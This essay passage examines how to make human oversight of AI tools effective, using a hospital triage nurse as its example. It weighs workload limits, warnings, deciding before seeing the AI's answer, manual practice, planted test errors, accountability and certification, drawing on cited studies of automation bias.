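An inspector could find some of these problems before anyone starts work by dividing the length of a shift by the number of cases. A nurse who needs two minutes for each review can do 240 in an eight-hour shift without a break. If the hospital sends her 600 cases, she has 48 seconds for each, and training her about automation bias won't give her more time.

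Other conditions also affect each other. Independent information is useless without time to look at it, and even available information can go unused. The flight simulation students described earlier followed wrong instructions even though their instruments showed the correct information. Rare errors make feedback scarce. If a tool errs once in 500 cases, a nurse who reviews 50 cases a day will meet an error about once every ten days. If she misses it and nobody tells her, she gets no feedback from it.

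Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher on technology and society, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they have little control over. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. A nurse who approves 600 cases a day has her name on each of them, although the hospital set her workload and the maker wrote the software. A rule that requires her approval then protects the hospital and the maker from blame, and gives them less reason to reduce the workload or fix the software.

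### Can warnings keep people alert?

The easiest remedy is to tell people about a system's weaknesses. In the skin lesion study, Ventura and colleagues told one group that rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the AI's prediction. This group judged individual predictions differently from the group given the least information. After the researchers controlled for participants' backgrounds, the groups' overall trust in the system didn't differ significantly. Calibration also didn't improve over the 15 cases.

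The cases people happened to see explained about 31% of the variation in how well their trust in individual predictions matched the AI's performance, compared with about 3% for the introductory information. Some of this gap comes from the measure itself, because the AI was right more often in some sets of cases than in others. The study measured what people thought of the predictions, not whether they followed them.

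General warnings have done no better. *Interacting with fallible AI* (2025) describes four experiments with 61 students in a laboratory and 70 people online. Participants sorted images into two categories, first alone and later with supposed AI advice. The advice was right about 90% of the time at first, but its accuracy gradually fell to 45% before recovering. The researchers advised half the participants to be cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the advice.

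The researchers measured performance with *d′* ("d-prime"), which is zero for someone who can't tell the categories apart and rises as they get better at it. The table shows how advice changed people's scores compared with working alone.

| Instruction | Change when advice was right | Change when advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | +1.5 | −0.68 |
| Remain cautious | +1.4 | −0.64 |

The warning made people benefit slightly less from good advice. It may have protected them slightly from bad advice, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Participants noticed when the advice got worse and reported less trust in it, but they didn't know which answers to reject, and their performance fell from about 2.0 to about 1.3 or 1.4 in both groups.

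Both groups had heard that the AI could make errors, so the experiment compared a stronger warning with a weaker one. It also gave the warning only at the start. In a 2024 study by Bo and colleagues, cited in the paper, a disclaimer that stayed on the screen did reduce over-reliance. A notice in a manual is closer to the warning given only at the start, which did not reduce it.

Tools that help people interpret an AI's answer may increase delegation. In the study of video questions, Chiatti and colleagues showed some participants an editable diagram of what the AI had supposedly seen. These participants chose stronger forms of delegation than those who saw only text. The groups were small and uneven. It may also be reasonable to rely more on an answer that can be inspected. But makers can't assume that an explanation will lead people to check the AI's answers more.

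### Should people decide before they see the AI's answer?

A nurse who chooses a category before the tool shows its own has to examine the patient. In *To Trust or to Think*, the 2021 study of meals and carbohydrates, Buçinca and colleagues tested designs meant to stop people from quickly agreeing with the AI. In one, participants decided before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. In another, they had to wait for the suggestion. Taken together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing an explanation, but participants liked the most effective ones least.

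The evidence for having people decide before they see the AI's answer is more encouraging than the evidence for warnings, because this design changes what people do at the moment of decision. But it also takes more time. If a nurse needs two minutes to reach her own view, doing so for 150 patients takes five hours, which uses up most of the time the tool was supposed to save.

A hospital could instead hide the tool's answer for a random tenth of patients until the nurse has chosen a category. This would take 30 minutes and show how often the nurse and the tool disagree. Even when the right answer isn't known, a sudden rise in disagreement could reveal a faulty update to the tool. For the other nine tenths of patients, the check would help prevent automation bias only by keeping the nurse in practice.

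Having people periodically do a task by hand is also meant to keep them in practice. In a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, some participants in a flight simulation temporarily took over a task from the automation. They later detected its failures better than participants who had left the task automated throughout. The benefit appeared within a single session, so the experiment doesn't show how often a nurse would need to work without a tool to stay alert for years.

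Manual work can also harm patients if the tool is better than the nurse. Suppose the tool makes errors with 5% of patients, and nurses usually catch 30% of them, so 3.5% of patients end up in the wrong category. Nurses working without the tool get 8% wrong. If one shift in ten is manual and this practice raises their catch rate on the other shifts to 60%, the overall rate is

(0.9 × 2%) + (0.1 × 8%) = 2.6%.

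The practice is worthwhile, but if it raises the catch rate only to 40%, the overall rate is again 3.5% and the hospital gains nothing from the extra work. Practising on recorded cases would avoid the risk to patients, though nurses may pay closer attention to an exercise than to routine work.

### What can planted errors do?

Airports face the same problem as hospitals, since a security officer may search thousands of bags without finding a weapon. In laboratory searches, people miss rare targets far more often than common ones. Many airports therefore insert fictional threats into X-ray images of real bags and tell the officer afterwards whether she caught them. This makes targets less rare and lets the airport measure performance.

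A hospital could occasionally show the nurse a wrong category in the same way. Planted errors have a known right answer, which ordinary records lack, and they build up faster than real ones. If the tool makes two errors in 1,000 cases, the hospital would have to review 50,000 cases to observe 100 real errors, but only 5,000 to observe 100 planted ones if it plants 20 in every 1,000.

The number of planted errors matters because small samples give unreliable results. If a nurse catches 14 of 20, her measured rate is 70%, but the approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 50% to 90%. If a team catches 70 of 100, the rate is the same but the interval runs from 61% to 79%. A hospital could therefore judge a team by its catch rate long before it could judge each nurse fairly.

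Planting errors is riskier in triage than in baggage screening, because a false category could leave a sick patient in the waiting room, while a false image of a knife harms nobody. The software would have to reveal the right category immediately after the nurse responded, and a fault in that step could injure someone. Nurses might also learn to recognise the planted errors. If these were easier to spot than real ones, the hospital would overestimate how good its oversight was. If planted errors were too frequent, staff might start rejecting correct categories.

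I have found no trial that compares planted errors with ordinary review in an emergency department that uses AI, so I can only infer the value of planted errors there from other kinds of work.

### Does accountability help?

In a 2000 experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some students that they would have to justify their performance on simulated flight tasks. Those held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation bias errors. Making students accountable for other parts of the task didn't have the same benefit.

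If a hospital judges its nurse on speed, she has a reason to approve the tool's categories more quickly. If it punishes her only for accepting a wrong category, she has a reason to override the tool whenever she is unsure, which is the overcorrection that worries Laux and Ruschemeier. She should answer both for accepting wrong categories and for overriding correct ones, but only when she had the time and information to avoid the error. Otherwise she may be blamed for failures she could not prevent, a position Elish calls a "moral crumple zone".

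The students also knew in advance that someone would ask about their work. A nurse whose decisions are examined only if a patient dies is in a different position, even if she is legally responsible for all of them. Regularly discussing a small sample of decisions with the people who made them would be closer to the experiment than threatening to punish them after a disaster.

### Certificates that test the overseer

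A certificate could require evidence that oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on how well people oversee a system. A checklist can confirm that the triage tool has a stop button and a warning about automation bias, but only an experiment can show whether nurses catch the tool's mistakes.

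One test before sale wouldn't be enough, because human oversight may weaken later and depends on each hospital's staffing. If certificates expired after a year, someone would have to check again. But if renewal only repeated the checklist, the hospital would pay for a new document without learning how well its nurses oversee the system. Frequent renewal could also favour large companies that can afford it.

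Renewal could instead depend on records from the hospitals that use the tool. Chiatti and colleagues propose recording which parts of a task people hand over, what they check afterwards, and when they take back control. They haven't yet tested this method. Combined with planted errors, such records could show whether nurses check and whether their checks work. The records would also let managers watch staff closely, and nurses who feared punishment might open every case without reading it to improve the figures.

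A regulator would also have to decide what happens when oversight fails the test. Suppose it approved a tool on the assumption that nurses catch 80% of its errors, but hospitals report that they catch only 30%. The hospitals could give each nurse fewer cases or limit the tool to simple ones. The maker could also apply for approval without counting on human checks, and the examiner would then judge whether the tool's error rate was low enough without them.
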